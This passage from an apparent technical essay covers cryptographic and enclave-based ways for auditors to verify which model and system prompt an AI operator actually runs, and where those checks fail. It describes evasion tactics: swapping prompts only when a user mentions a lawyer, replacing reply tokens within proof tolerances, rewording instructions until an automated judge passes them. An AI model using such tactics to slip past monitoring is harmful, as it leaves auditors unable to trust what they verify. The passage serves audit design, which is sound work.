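Proving a reply still takes far more work than producing it. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took under 15 minutes per run on models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed it on a smaller model. Anthropic and its academic partners released FlashProve in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). Solberg's system, Sable, dates from the same month, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes the progress since zkLLM. The three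 systems ran on different hardware with texts of different lengths, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Time to check | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, on average | 17 to 21 seconds | Yes |
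| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds | No |

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way to show that a reply came from the promised model and not from a cheaper substitute or an attacker. The operator first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. After that, proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as serving the model normally.

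FlashProve's tests used texts of 1,024 tokens, so a commercial prompt of 7,500 tokens wouldn't fit. Solberg points out that by default each proof checks only one token of the reply. Sable checks every token and can handle 16,384 of them in 398 seconds.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, but this matters less in a confidential review because the auditor has already read the prompt. About 20,000 proofs would also reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable suits operators that use open-weight models.

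FlashProve and Sable prove the calculations of a version of the model that uses whole numbers, whereas ordinary services use rounded decimals, which can vary slightly from one run to the next. The start-up Attestable also uses whole numbers for much of the calculation, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Converting a model to whole numbers changes some of its answers. In Solberg's test, the converted version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. An operator that uses such a system has to serve customers the converted model, and the auditor should test that version.

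In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid the conversion and explicitly covers system prompts. The operator commits to its hidden prompts, its templates and the text that its software inserts, and every proof checks this commitment. Padding the prompt to a fixed length keeps the proof from revealing the prompt's original length. The service runs normally, and afterwards the operator proves a random sample of the calculation. According to Song, the commitment check catches a substituted prompt whichever parts the sample covers.

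An operator could still alter the reply. With the default settings, a proof can pass even if just under half of the tokens break the rules for choosing them. Suppose a 40-token reply uses ten tokens to name the Irish Data Protection Commission. The operator could run the approved prompt, replace those ten tokens and still produce a valid proof. Lowering the limit to 10% would allow only three replaced tokens, but the proof would require about 6.6 times as much computation.

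Song's system is also much slower so far, taking 450 seconds to prove a response from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. Song has not finished the proof that this version hides everything it should. Changing the prompt currently requires repeating a setup step that took about an hour for the same model.

### Checking only some conversations

Operators could reduce the computation needed by proving only the replies that an auditor selects. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider commits to its model and, with every reply, to a record of the calculation. The auditor sends messages that look like an ordinary user's and later demands proofs for some of the replies. The provider can't substitute clean records for those replies, because it committed to the original records before it knew which replies the auditor would choose. The records take up only about a kilobyte per token, even for the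 largest open models.

The same approach could work for prompts. If an operator used an unapproved prompt in 5% of conversations, chosen at random, an auditor who checked 60 conversations would have a 95% chance of catching it. If the operator switched prompts only when a user mentioned a lawyer, the auditor would have to mention one to catch the switch.

### When a rule needs a judge

An operator could prove that a committed prompt doesn't contain the word *regulator*, but it couldn't prove in the same way that the prompt contains no instruction to mislead users, because "an instruction to mislead users" has no mathematical definition. A person or a model has to judge whether the prompt contains one, and the proof can show only what verdict that judge gave on the committed text.

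Reviewers might disagree about whether WhatsApp's note was misleading. Requiring them to be unanimous, as Lin and colleagues did, produces fewer false accusations but lets more doubtful instructions pass.

An operator that didn't want any outsider to read its prompt could ask a model to judge it inside an enclave and publish the signed verdict. The attestation would be valid even if the verdict was wrong, so relying on it would be risky. One of Jin and colleagues' safety filters, Llama Guard 3, detected only 54% of the unsafe content in a standard test set, and 41% of the content it flagged was safe. The filter judged chat messages, not system prompts, and a stronger model would probably do better.

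A dishonest operator could also reword an instruction until it passed. If a judge had an independent 46% chance of missing each version, an operator who tried ten would have a 99.8% chance of getting at least one through. Jin and colleagues warn that developers can practise against a public filter. An auditor could keep the judge secret, as Schnabl and colleagues do with their tests, and require operators to log a commitment before each attempt. A person would then have good reason to read any prompt that was approved after nine rejections.

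### Prompts assembled for each request

Many products build a new prompt for every message. The software may insert the date, the user's account type, a list of tools or a page from the help centre. The full text then has a different hash each time, and nobody can approve every version in advance. The operator has to commit to the assembly procedure instead, including the template, the code that fills it in and the material that code can draw on.

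WhatsApp's notes were in the help pages, so a commitment to the bot's standing system prompt might not have covered them. The operator could have passed a review of that prompt and still told the bot not to mention regulators.

To include the help pages, the operator can build a Merkle tree by hashing each page, hashing the results in pairs and repeating until one hash is left. That final hash commits the operator to all 545 pages, and about ten other hashes are enough to prove that a particular page belongs to the approved set. If the software added a hidden note to a page after the review, its proof would fail.

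An operator can't commit in advance to the results of a web search, but an enclave can hash the complete input, as Bicakci's does. An auditor who is later given the text can then check that it matches what the model received. Song also requires the software to label each piece of text by its source, so that a user's message or a search result can't introduce the markers reserved for the system's instructions. Neither method shows that the search results were true.

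An assembly procedure can be harder to review than a fixed prompt. If the software can include or leave out each of 20 paragraphs independently, there are more than a million possible prompts. The auditor can read each paragraph and the condition that adds it, but two paragraphs that are harmless on their own may have a bad effect together. Testing the combinations that customers are most likely to receive would catch some of these problems.

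### Proving where an obfuscated prompt came from

If the operator runs an obfuscated prompt *s*′, the auditor can read the original *s* but needs evidence that *s*′ came from it. In Schnabl and colleagues' system, when a full model is too large for an enclave's memory, the developer can load it into another enclave that compresses it and signs a statement linking the hashes of the two versions. An operator could similarly load *s* and the obfuscation program into an enclave and publish an attestation linking the commitments to *s* and *s*′.

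The auditor would have to review everything else that goes into the conversion. The search finds a soft prompt that reproduces the replies in its training samples, so an operator could supply replies written under a different prompt and get a soft prompt that follows that different prompt. To prevent this, the enclave should generate the replies itself from *s*. The auditor should also see the sample messages and any decoy that the operator adds.

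Converting a model honestly can still change its behaviour. In Schnabl and colleagues' tests, the compressed Llama model in the enclave answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model outside it. They attribute the gap to the lower precision and a difference in context size. An attestation that the compressed model is a copy of the original would be correct, even though the copy performs worse.

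Cryptographers have studied the same problem for ordinary programs. *Verifiable Functional Encryption* (Badrinarayanan, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) gave the first formal definition and construction of verifiable indistinguishability obfuscation. The paper began with functional encryption, in which an authority issues keys that reveal only a chosen function of the encrypted data. Existing definitions assumed an honest authority, so a dishonest one could make the results wrong. The recipient of an obfuscated program faces a similar risk, because whoever obfuscated it may have started from the wrong program.

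The recipient wants to know that there is some program *P* for which

φ(*P*) = 1 and *P*′(*x*) = *P*(*x*) for every input *x*,

where *P*′ is the obfuscated program and φ is a test that *P* has to pass. For example, φ might check that *P* never sends data to an outside address. The recipient should be able to confirm this without seeing *P*.

Neither condition is easy to meet for system prompts. Existing obfuscation methods make *s*′ imitate *s* only approximately. If φ is "contains no instruction to mislead users", somebody still has to judge whether *s* satisfies it.

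An operator could in principle avoid relying on an enclave by giving a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the approved obfuscation program on *s*. FlashProve takes 72 times as long to prove an ordinary reply as to generate it. At that ratio, proving Pape and colleagues' four-hour search would take about 12 days for each new version of the prompt. The systems above prove replies rather than this kind of search, so the actual time could be quite different.

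Neither an attestation nor such a proof shows that the conversion preserved a rarely triggered rule, so the auditor still has to test the model running *s*′ on inputs that should trigger each rule.
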